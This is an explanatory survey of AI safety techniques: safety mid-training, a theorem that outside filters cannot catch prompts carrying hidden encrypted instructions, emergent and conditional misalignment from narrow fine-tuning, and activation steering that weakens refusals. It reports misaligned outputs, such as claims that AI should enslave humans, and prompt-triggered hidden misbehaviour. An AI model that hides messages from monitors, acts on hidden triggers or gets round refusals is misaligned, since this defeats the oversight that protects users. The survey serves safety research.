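In OpenAI's tests, its o1 model resisted more adversarial prompts than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests on XSTest. The company also reports that o1's safety training carried over well to unfamiliar safety problems. However, o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

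### Teaching safety earlier

*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang et al., 2026) argues that developers add safety too late. A model first learns general reasoning from large amounts of text. Later safety training often concentrates on refusals, which can interfere with that reasoning. The paper's method adds a stage between initial training and instruction tuning where the model learns about safety and ordinary tasks together.

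The process begins with 185,000 prompts, some harmful and some ordinary. For each one, the base model writes a document that sets out the task, its goal, the relevant knowledge, the constraints, the possible consequences of answering, the best way to respond, and how to check the facts. The headings are the same whether the prompt is a maths problem or an attempt to steal a password. The base model then uses the document and a reference answer to write a chain of reasoning and its own answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, accepts only results that pass its checks and score at least 4 out of 5. Rejected examples go through up to three more rounds.

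The accepted material is about 200 million tokens. The model is trained on it with the ordinary next-token objective over the whole text, including the prompts. Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the effect survived later SFT on general tasks with no safety examples. Each pair in this table gives the figure for the original base model, followed by the figure for the model with safety mid-training.

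| Model | Attack success rate before SFT | Attack success rate after general SFT | General ability after general SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% → 8.4% | 26.3% → 11.2% | 51.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% → 6.6% | 13.6% → 7.6% | 59.4 → 74.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% → 4.9% | 11.6% → 5.1% | 70.7 → 78.2 |

These averages leave out four benchmarks that share sources with the training data. The gains in general ability depend partly on the baseline, though. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the original 8B model on reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, it scored 77.6, almost the same as the mid-trained model. The fine-tuned model's attack success rate was 20.4%, so the mid-trained model was still safer.

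The most informative experiment kept the data the same and changed only the training stage. Zhao and colleagues found that using the reasoning examples for ordinary SFT on the 4B model gave an attack success rate of 22.8%, the same as with standard SFT, while using them for mid-training lowered it to 7.5%. The proportion of harmful prompts also mattered. A model trained only on harmful prompts had an attack success rate of zero, but it refused many more harmless requests and did worse on general tasks. A mix with 25% harmful prompts gave the best balance.

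Reinforcement learning on general tasks gave a similar result. Without any safety data or safety rewards, it lowered the 4B base model's safety score by 13.2 points more than a mixed run did, but the mid-trained model's by only 1.4 points more. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion weights, and the test prompts came from fixed benchmarks, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models or attackers who adapt to the defence.

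### Why put the judgement in the model?

Advocates of training argue that a model has to understand a request to answer it, so it is also well placed to judge whether the request is safe. Suppose a parent writes to a pharmacy's AI assistant, "She's only 20 kilos, would half be enough?" A small guard model might find nothing to flag, but the main model has to work out that the question is about a child's dose to answer usefully. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues argue that the knowledge a model needs to help an owner back into an account also helps it recognise a request that would let a stranger in.

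Understanding isn't enough, however, because models don't always act on their own safety judgements. SAGE tries to close this gap with a prompt. Advocates of training safety into the weights would instead train the model to act on its judgements, as deliberative alignment and safety mid-training both try to do.

A second argument is that no list of rules covers every case. A trained model may extend a principle to requests its developers never imagined, while a rule written in code applies only to the cases its author specified. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because a researcher had to think of even the unfamiliar cases in a benchmark.

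A model trained for safety doesn't need policy text in each query, although it uses extra tokens if it reasons about its rules. Its safety behavior is stored in the weights, so people who download a published model start with whatever refusals the training produced. They can train those refusals away, and further training can weaken them even when the data is harmless.

Training may have made the pharmacy's assistant cautious about doses in general, but its weights contain nothing about a review that began this afternoon. If the guidance for one drug has changed, the assistant can't take that into account until somebody supplies the new guidance.

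### A theorem about filters

The strongest theoretical support for building judgement into the model comes from cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a powerful, untrusted model with filters around it. A filter's builders may prompt the model and study its answers, but the filter can't use the model's weights. The filter should also need less compute than the model, since otherwise an operator could use the filter instead.

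Their main theorem starts with any generator of varied, innocent prompts. It states that there exist a model and a generator of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed, long time to solve. The classic example asks for

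$$f(n,r) = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who lacks the primes has to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times in sequence, and extra computers don't help. Anyone who knows them can take a shortcut. With $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the slow route takes ten squarings. The shortcut divides the exponent, 1,024, by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$ and keeps the remainder, 4. Since $2^4 = 16$, the answer is 16. In a real puzzle, $n$ is too large to factor and $t$ is enormous.

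The proof also relies on the fact that a language model makes random choices as it writes. Ball and colleagues replace those choices with an encrypted message that looks random, so no fast test can distinguish the resulting prompt from an innocent one. The key to the message is the solution to a time-lock puzzle. The model in the proof recovers the choices from the text and has enough time to solve the puzzle, so it decrypts the message and obeys it. A much faster filter doesn't have enough time even to detect that there is a message.

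Other theorems extend the result to filters that can run for any polynomial amount of time (the usual standard for efficient computation), if the model and the attacker share a secret key or the model has a public key. These versions need only more basic assumptions about encryption. Another theorem covers filters on the model's output, including filters that run for longer than the model. A last theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, and it assumes that some watermarks survive the rewriting.

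Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. But their theorems prove only that some models exist which no efficient filter can make safe, not that the models people use are among them. The model in the main proof is built to find and obey hidden messages, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that it may be contrived, but they reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed a theoretical oddity.

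Some of the add-on modules described earlier also fall outside the theorems' conditions. When a model checks its own draft, the checker is as powerful as the model, so the main theorem doesn't apply. Ball and colleagues would then ask who ensures that the checker is safe. Their theorem about outputs covers powerful checkers, but it relies on a definition of harm that no efficient filter can evaluate. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The pharmacy's rule is close to this case, because a draft that states a number of tablets is not hard to spot.

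The theorems also don't show that fine-tuning works, and a fine-tuned model could itself have the hidden behaviour that defeats the filter. Ball and colleagues cite research that found safety training to be shallow. In one case, DPO taught a model to bypass toxic material without removing it, and in another, training mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer. The theorems are a good reason not to rely on outside filters alone when a model is untrusted and its users are determined, but they don't favour training over filters in a case like the pharmacy's.

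### Narrow training with broad effects

The main objection to fine-tuning is that it can change more than the trainer intended. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, first reported in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. In reply to questions unrelated to code, it also praised Nazi ideology, gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

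The control experiments make it unlikely that fine-tuning on just any data would have had this effect. Training on secure code did not produce it. Training on the same insecure code also did not produce it on the same tests when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content.

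However, the headline rate depends on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original team chose the eight questions after seeing interesting answers, and that a set of 48 questions chosen in advance gave a rate of 6%. Using their own 240 prompts, Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights.

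Other experiments produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models by using bad advice instead of code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and 17% to 35% of their answers were then misaligned. With good advice on the same subjects, the rate never exceeded 0.5%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 datasets and scored them from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored so low because the LoRA adapter reached fewer of the relevant components in its architecture.

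### What later work found about causes

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a helper network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. This suggests that the model had learned to represent malicious characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers made it more likely to write as one of them.

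Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models, along with weaker features for refusal and for the assistant's identity. They traced the harmful features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from them did. The form or phrasing of the training data therefore matters as well as its subject.

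The starting model also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well it would answer them afterwards. Researchers still disagree about why the misalignment spreads so widely, and some of it may come from superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in answer length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

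### Remedies and hidden failures

The same tendency to generalise can also help. In OpenAI's experiments, 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, as far as the tests could show. Harmless examples from an unrelated field could also work. However, the finding about answer lengths suggests that such quick recoveries may be less general than they appear.

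Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping the training earlier. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven, stopping in time kept at least 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on training runs with a 32-billion-weight coding model. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules but didn't find a strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. Early stopping seems worth trying, but a trainer would have to check each model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, a safe stopping point means only that the tests found no statistically significant harm there.

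In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training and remove it afterwards. The prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In three settings, this greatly reduced broad misalignment while the model still learned the narrow task. In one of them, the data that caused the misalignment contained nothing harmful, only odd tastes in art and music, which shows that a trainer can't always recognise risky examples by reading them.

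Some remedies hide misalignment instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Further training on as many as 10,000 good examples left a similar weakness, and inoculated models could misbehave when a prompt merely resembled the one from training. These remedies are still useful because they reduced misalignment overall, but a low rate of misaligned answers on a standard test doesn't show that they worked for all prompts.

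Outside filters can fail on training data as well as on prompts. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a model on number sequences from a misaligned model. They had first removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the training could still pass on the misalignment.

This research is mostly about training on bad examples, while safety training uses good ones. Control models trained on matched datasets with good answers remained almost entirely aligned, so emergent misalignment is not evidence that safety training makes models malicious. It does show that training can affect a model's behavior outside the topic of the dataset. Advocates want safety training to carry over to cases that no rule lists, and these experiments confirm that both good and bad behavior can carry over this way.

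The pharmacy could run into this problem by accident. Suppose the review finds that the old dosing guidance was wrong, and the pharmacy later fine-tunes its assistant on past conversations to improve its tone. Those logs would include incorrect medical advice in a model's own phrasing, the kind of data that has caused emergent misalignment in experiments. Because the incorrect advice would be a small share of the training data, standard tests might not detect a problem, while the assistant could still give bad answers to questions like the old ones. This is only a conjecture from experiments with far more bad data, but removing the old dosing answers before training would be a precaution that takes little effort.

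*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering vectors, like fine-tuning, can have such broad effects. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, strengthening a single feature made 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

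## The case for acting on activations

Prompts and training both work indirectly, because the model still has to turn the text or the training examples into behaviour. Activation steering directly changes the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. Advocates argue that this takes effect as quickly as a prompt and doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. However, the same activations carry everything else the model is working on, so changing them can affect more than the intended behaviour.

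### A steering vector as a difference of means

Subtracting one average from another isolates a behaviour because averaging cancels whatever the two sets of examples have in common. Suppose that the activation for each refused request is the sum of a content part $c$, which depends on the topic and wording, and a part $s$ that appears whenever the model is about to refuse. Requests that the model answers have only the content part. With a bar for an average, the steering vector is then

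$$v = (\bar{c}_P + s) - \bar{c}_N = s + (\bar{c}_P - \bar{c}_N)$$

If the two sets cover the same topics, the last bracket is close to zero and $v$ is close to $s$. If the refused requests are all about weapons and the others are all about cooking, $v$ also contains the difference between weapons and cooking. Some methods therefore use matched pairs of texts. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a widely used method, uses pairs that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the letter of the answer.

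Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two refused requests have the activations (4, 1) and (4, 3), and two answered requests have (1, 2) and (3, 2). The averages are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so $v = (2, 0)$. For a new request with $h = (2, 1)$ and a strength of $\alpha = 0.5$, steering gives

$$h' = h + \alpha v = (2, 1) + 0.5 \times (2, 0) = (3, 1)$$

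The second number has not changed, so the vector may seem to have affected nothing except refusal. But models rarely keep each concept in a number of its own. Later layers read many concepts as weighted sums, which correspond to directions. Suppose the direction $f = (0.6, 0.8)$ tracks something unrelated, such as how formal the answer should be. Its reading changes as well:

$$f \cdot h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0, \qquad f \cdot h' = 0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$$

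The answer would unintentionally become more formal. The change of 0.6 equals $\alpha\,(f \cdot v)$, so this kind of side effect grows with the steering strength and with the overlap between the two directions. It disappears only when the directions are at right angles.

### Projection

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it started. Projection takes the starting point into account. If $u$ is the steering vector scaled to length one, then

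$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

removes whatever the activation contains along $u$. In the example, $u = (1, 0)$ and (2, 1) becomes (0, 1). An engineer can use this to suppress a behaviour, or can add back a fixed amount so that every activation ends with the same reading along $u$. With a target of 3, both (2, 1) and (5, 1) become (3, 1).

Projection can also protect another direction, by removing the overlap from the steering vector before anyone uses it. Protecting $f$ gives

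$$v^{\perp} = v - (f \cdot v)\,f = (2, 0) - 1.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, -0.96)$$

Adding half of this to $h$ gives (2.64, 0.52) and leaves the reading along $f$ at 2.0. However, the first number rises by 0.64 instead of 1, and the second number falls, which may disturb a third concept.

### Deciding when to steer

To avoid steering harmless requests, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) adds a second vector that represents the condition for steering. The method compares the current activation with this vector and steers only if the match passes a threshold. The results depend heavily on settings such as this threshold. *PatchBench* (2026) points out that researchers usually judge such methods by overall refusal and attack rates, which can hide changes to individual harmless answers.

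*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) combines a condition with both addition and projection. A classifier gives the request a harmfulness score, $g(x)$, and the program then applies

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \lambda u & \text{if } g(x) > \tau \\ h - (u \cdot h)\,u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $u$ is the refusal direction, $\lambda$ is the strength and $\tau$ is the threshold. The method is for languages with little training text, and it takes both $u$ and $\lambda$ from better-covered languages. The second line reduces over-refusal, but it raises the cost of a mistake. If the classifier misses a harmful request, the program removes whatever tendency to refuse the model had.

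Other methods steer more selectively. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) selects which individual tokens to steer and uses projection to set the strength. *GAPS* (2026) also selects numbers within an activation, editing a number only if its current value is more typical of the unwanted concept than of the desired one.

### Learned interventions and probes

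Instead of a fixed vector with a switch, *AlphaSteer* (2025) fits a matrix $\Delta$ that computes the change from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \Delta h, \qquad \Delta h \approx \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for harmless requests} \\ r & \text{for harmful requests} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is a refusal direction. This makes the decision and the edit in one step, but it is harder to see why the method steered a particular answer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) uses a single adjustable gate for each token, so an engineer can read off which tokens triggered the steering. In its own comparison on three models, it kept more general ability than AlphaSteer at a given level of steering success.

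A probe can also work without steering. It computes a score such as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, with $w$ and $b$ learned in training, and the surrounding program can use the score to withhold an answer or pass the conversation to a person. Because a probe doesn't change the activations, it can't cause the side effect in the worked example, but it can still be wrong. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, fitted probes for 67 behaviours in three models, and between 37 and 46 met their standard for reliability. They found working steering vectors for 47 to 52 of the behaviours, so detecting a behaviour from the activations isn't always easier than changing it.

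### Why steer at all?

The simplest advantage of steering is that its strength is adjustable. An operator who finds a model slightly too cautious can lower $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.4, while a prompt has no equivalent setting. Setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the original model exactly. Unlike a written policy, a vector adds no tokens to the input, so it leaves more room for a long conversation, and the program can reapply it at every token.

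Steering needs little data. Goyal and Daumé computed vectors from 256 training examples in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, and some other studies used fewer. To compute a difference of means, the model only has to process each example once.

An operator can also keep several vectors and use only the one that a situation calls for. Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, built SafeSteer on this idea. They give the example of a crime-themed game, where characters must be able to talk about crime but some content should remain off limits. SafeSteer computes one vector for each category of harm by subtracting the average activation on unsafe texts from the average on safe ones. It aims for safe answers that stay on the topic, so it doesn't push the model towards refusing. They tested three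 categories on two Llama models that lacked the extensive safety training of Meta's chat version:

| Category | Unsafe answers, Llama-2-7B | Unsafe answers, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 80.3% → 58.0% | 80.1% → 0.67% |
| Terrorism and organised crime | 82.7% → 48.0% | 85.3% → 3.3% |
| Hate speech | 56.7% → 32.0% | 61.3% → 2.9% |

The same method almost eliminated unsafe answers in Llama-3-8B but left about half of them or more in the other model. A separate scoring model also rated Llama-3-8B's steered answers as less coherent in all three categories, with scores falling from about 2.4 to 2.0 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4. Some of the reduction in unsafe answers may therefore have come from worse writing.

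On a second dataset, Ghosh and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B away from answers about physical harm, using safe examples that were either matched to the harmful ones or general instructions on many topics. Unsafe answers fell from 80% to zero with both kinds. But the coherence score fell by about 0.97 points with the matched examples and by only 0.46 with the general ones, contrary to what the argument for matched pairs would lead us to expect. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that SafeSteer isn't reliable enough to be the only safety filter.

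### A direction for each input

SafeSteer uses one direction for a whole category. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a single concept can need several directions. A truthful answer, for example, may be a confident statement, a careful hedge or a refusal to comment. A single direction averaged over all of these can push a model towards whichever kind it produces most easily, which for a chat model is often a refusal.

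IDEEA sorts the activations for good and bad examples into clusters, usually two to six of each. It pairs each bad cluster with a good one so that the resulting directions agree as closely as possible. For each input, it uses the direction that best fits the current activation. It applies these directions only in the attention heads, which are parallel parts of the attention step, where a probe best separates the good examples from the bad.

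The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score combines truthfulness with informativeness, so a model can't do well by answering "I have no comment" every time. Averaged over six models, the better version of IDEEA raised the score by 34.2% relative to the unsteered model, compared with 17.4% for the best rival method. On Llama-2-7B, IDEEA reduced refusals from 36.5% of answers to 8.1%, while a method with one fixed direction reduced them to 30.6%.

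In a safety test on Llama-3-8B, the other version of IDEEA raised the share of safe answers from 74.0% to 84.7%. Steering with a feature from a sparse autoencoder raised it to 91.7%, but this method lowered the truthfulness score by an average of 15.7% on the three models where Wang and colleagues could test it.

Wang and colleagues also compared steering with prompting in a game where the model divides money between itself and a partner. IDEEA strengthened four social traits by an average of 292%, compared with 272% for a system prompt that named the trait and 460% for one that also explained how a person with that trait decides. They treat the last figure as an artificial upper limit because the prompt reveals the criteria. But operators can include the criteria in their prompts, as the pharmacy's system prompt would.

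### A vector for the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy runs an open model on its own server, so that it can edit the activations. The staff could write a few hundred dosing questions about the drug under review and pair each with two answers, one that refers the customer to a pharmacist and one that gives a dose. Subtracting the average activations for the dose answers from the average for the referral answers would give a vector that points towards referral.

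On its own, that vector might make the assistant refer every customer to a pharmacist, so the staff also need a probe that detects when a question is about the dose of this particular drug. Suppose one direction in the activations has the value 1 for dosing questions and 0 for others, and a second has the value 1 when the conversation is about this drug and 0 otherwise. The sum is above 1.5 only when both are true, so a simple probe could express the rule. The staff would need to train it on many near misses, such as questions about this drug's side effects or the doses of other drugs, or it might learn to detect any question about medicine. A good probe could also catch a follow-up like "and how many of those?", because the activations may still contain information about the drug from earlier messages.

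Steering towards a safe answer that stays on topic, as SafeSteer aims to do, would be a poor choice for the pharmacy, because a vague answer about the dose could be worse than none. A method like *ALTSTEER* (2026), which steers towards constructive alternatives to a flat refusal, would suit it better, since a referral is one such alternative. But a vector can't explain that the guidance is under review or supply the corrected figures, so the staff would still need a prompt or a database for that.

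### Harmless steering and weaker refusals

In the worked example, the side effect was a more formal answer. A vector that changes how the model responds to harmful requests is a more serious problem. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that steering in a random direction made models comply with some harmful requests. The ICLR 2026 version reports a rise in harmful compliance from 0% to 1–13%, replacing the 2–27% in the first preprint. Steering with sparse autoencoder features for harmless concepts had a comparable effect, so a harmless label doesn't guarantee that a direction is safe to use.

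Developers don't usually steer at random, but steering toward ordinary goals can cause the same problem. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) computed one vector to make models refuse fewer harmless requests and another to make them answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. The first reduced Gemma-7B's refusal rate on such requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%.

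The steered models then received 400 plainly worded harmful requests. With the first vector, the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 2% to 38.5%. With the JSON vector, the rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0% to 11.5%, although the vector had nothing to do with safety. Adversarial requests also succeeded more often. The pharmacy could easily make the mistake of using a JSON vector, because its program needs structured output to look up medicines in a database.

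Standard checks can miss the harm that reducing over-refusal does to safety. Goyal and Daumé tested five ways of reducing over-refusal in four models. The versions they report in most detail included examples meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Most methods kept general ability largely intact, and the models still refused most plainly harmful requests. Under adversarial prompts, however, Llama-8B's share of safe responses fell from 55% by 19 to 30 percentage points. The drop was 25 points even with a method that used projection to keep its vector at right angles to the refusal direction.

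Steering can also weaken a model's safety. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports that the vectors that make a model refuse harmless requests can also make it comply with harmful ones, and *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that reversing the sign of a safety vector may increase unsafe behaviour. Anyone who can change $\alpha$ may therefore be able to make the model less safe than it would be with the protection switched off.

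### Overlap with the refusal direction

The leading explanation uses the same arithmetic as the worked example, but with a direction for harmfulness or refusal instead of formality. Suppose a model measures harmfulness as $w \cdot h$ and refuses when this value is high enough. Steering adds $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$ to the value. If this term is negative enough, the value for a harmful request falls below the refusal threshold.

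Xiong and colleagues found that a simple probe could separate harmful from harmless requests in every layer, and that steering moved the harmful ones towards the harmless group. They also found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer. An answer that starts with a JSON bracket skips the apology that usually opens a refusal, and the model tends to continue as it began.

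Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the overlap more directly in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, towards traits such as openness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. The changes were usually below 15 points for plainly worded requests and much larger for adversarial ones.

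They then measured the overlap between each steering vector and the refusal direction $r$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v, r) = \frac{v \cdot r}{\|v\|\,\|r\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. In the worked example, the similarity between $v$ and $f$ is $1.2 / (2 \times 1) = 0.6$. Under the type of attack that showed the effect most clearly, cosine similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in how the vectors affected the attack success rate in five of the six models, and almost none of it in the smallest model.

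Overlap with a single refusal direction is a good warning sign in these experiments, but it only partly explains the problem. When Li and colleagues projected the refusal direction out of their vectors, the effect on attack success shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed part.

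### Limiting side effects

One reply is to choose the examples used to build the vector more carefully. In a preliminary test, Xiong and colleagues added harmful prompts to those examples, and the new vector made the steered models safer than the original vector did while keeping them helpful. They also recommend treating a vector like a software patch and repeating the safety tests whenever its strength or layer changes.

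A more general approach is to look for the least disruptive edit. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage as the average squared change along all the directions that the engineer didn't mean to change:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[(f \cdot (h' - h))^2\big]$$

In the worked example, the single direction $f$ contributes $0.6^2 = 0.36$. With thousands of dimensions, many edited activations have the same length and the same reading along the steering direction but differ in the damage $D$. The method, called COAST, searches for the one with the lowest $D$. It can't list every meaningful direction, so it uses the model's activations on ordinary text to estimate which changes are damaging.

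At equal steering success, COAST preserved up to 20% more accuracy on general tasks than plain addition, and it slowed the models by 0.9% to 4%. Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, because a simple rotation towards the steering direction did almost as well. On Llama-3.2-3B, for example, average accuracy was 60.4% with COAST and 60.1% with rotation. Nguyen and colleagues measured steering success by how often the model complied with harmful requests, so their results don't show that COAST protects refusals.

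### Forecasting side effects

If side effects are hard to avoid, knowing about them in advance would help. Ong and colleagues steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and had another model score every answer for all 67 behaviours, from conciseness to the detection of harmful intent. On average, each vector changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions barely changed the scores in a small control test. This seems to conflict with *The Rogue Scalpel*, but an average score on mostly ordinary requests can stay the same while a few harmful requests start to succeed.

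Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects often aren't. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it express uncertainty more often, but steering towards expressing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Ong and colleagues instead estimate what the later layers do to a vector. From ordinary, unsteered text, they fit a matrix $W$ that predicts activations a few layers further on, and a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$. The forecast effect of vector $v_i$ on that behaviour is

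$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

The worked example shows why this can differ from a similarity check. The vector adds (1, 0) to the activation, which raises the reading along $f$ by 0.6. Suppose the next layers turn (1, 0) into (0.5, −1), and a later layer also reads formality along $f$. Its reading then changes by $0.6 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.5$, and the answer becomes less formal.

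For the side effects it ranked as largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted the size of the effects less accurately than a simple average of how sensitive each behaviour had been to other vectors.

Ong and colleagues also found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusals, which contradicts Li and colleagues. However, Li and colleagues counted successful attacks, while Ong and colleagues scored refusals on ordinary and borderline requests. Model size may also matter, since Ong and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion weights, and the one model where Li and colleagues found no relationship had 3 billion. Until someone runs both tests on the same larger models, low similarity to the refusal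 direction is weak evidence that a vector is safe.

If such a forecast predicted that the referral vector would make the assistant less willing to discuss side effects, the pharmacy's staff could test that first. They would still have to test the steered assistant with adversarial requests, because the forecasts don't cover those and Goyal and Daumé found the largest losses there.

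## How much protection each approach gives

Prompts, training and steering have each done well in some experiments, but those experiments used different models, requests and scoring methods. Two studies from 2026 each ran several methods through the same tests. One compares prompts with changes to activations and to next-token scores. The other compares DPO with activation steering, then adds a monitor that can block harmful answers.

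### Prompts, steering and score adjustments

Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on training-free methods. They found that 22 aimed to reduce unsafe answers or successful adversarial attacks, but few measured side effects. They then tested eight methods on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B.

Four of the methods change the input: the standard Llama 2 system prompt, SAGE, Goal Prioritization and intention analysis. Two edit activations. CAA had one vector for refusal and another for truthfulness, while SEA (spectral editing of activations) uses projections to strengthen what good examples have in common and suppress what bad ones do. The remaining two, DoLa and ROSE, adjust the next-token scores. ROSE runs the model a second time with a prompt that invites bad behaviour, and subtracts a share of those scores from the normal ones:

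$$\tilde{z}_t = z_t - \lambda z_t^{\text{bad}}$$

Here $z_t$ holds the scores for the token at position $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. A token that is likely only under the bad prompt becomes less likely in the answer.

Each model received up to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and up to 200 harmless ones from XSTest. The three smaller models also received two sets of adversarial requests. This table gives the results for two of those models.

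| Measure | Mistral-7B: attack success, set 1 / set 2 | Mistral-7B: over-refusal | Llama-2-7B: attack success, set 1 / set 2 | Llama-2-7B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% / 76% | 9% | 39.5% / 1% | 40% |
| System prompt | 10% / 61% | 23% | 29% / 1.5% | 91% |
| Goal Prioritization | 1% / 0.5% | 38% | 0% / 1.5% | 82% |
| Intention analysis | 1% / 7% | 36% | 0% / 0% | 100% |
| CAA, refusal vector | 39% / 10.5% | 19% | 45.5% / 0.5% | 34% |
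| CAA, truthfulness vector | 33% / 2% | 18% | 9.5% / 0% | 49% |
| ROSE | 18% / 25.5% | 12% | 30.5% / 1% | 40% |

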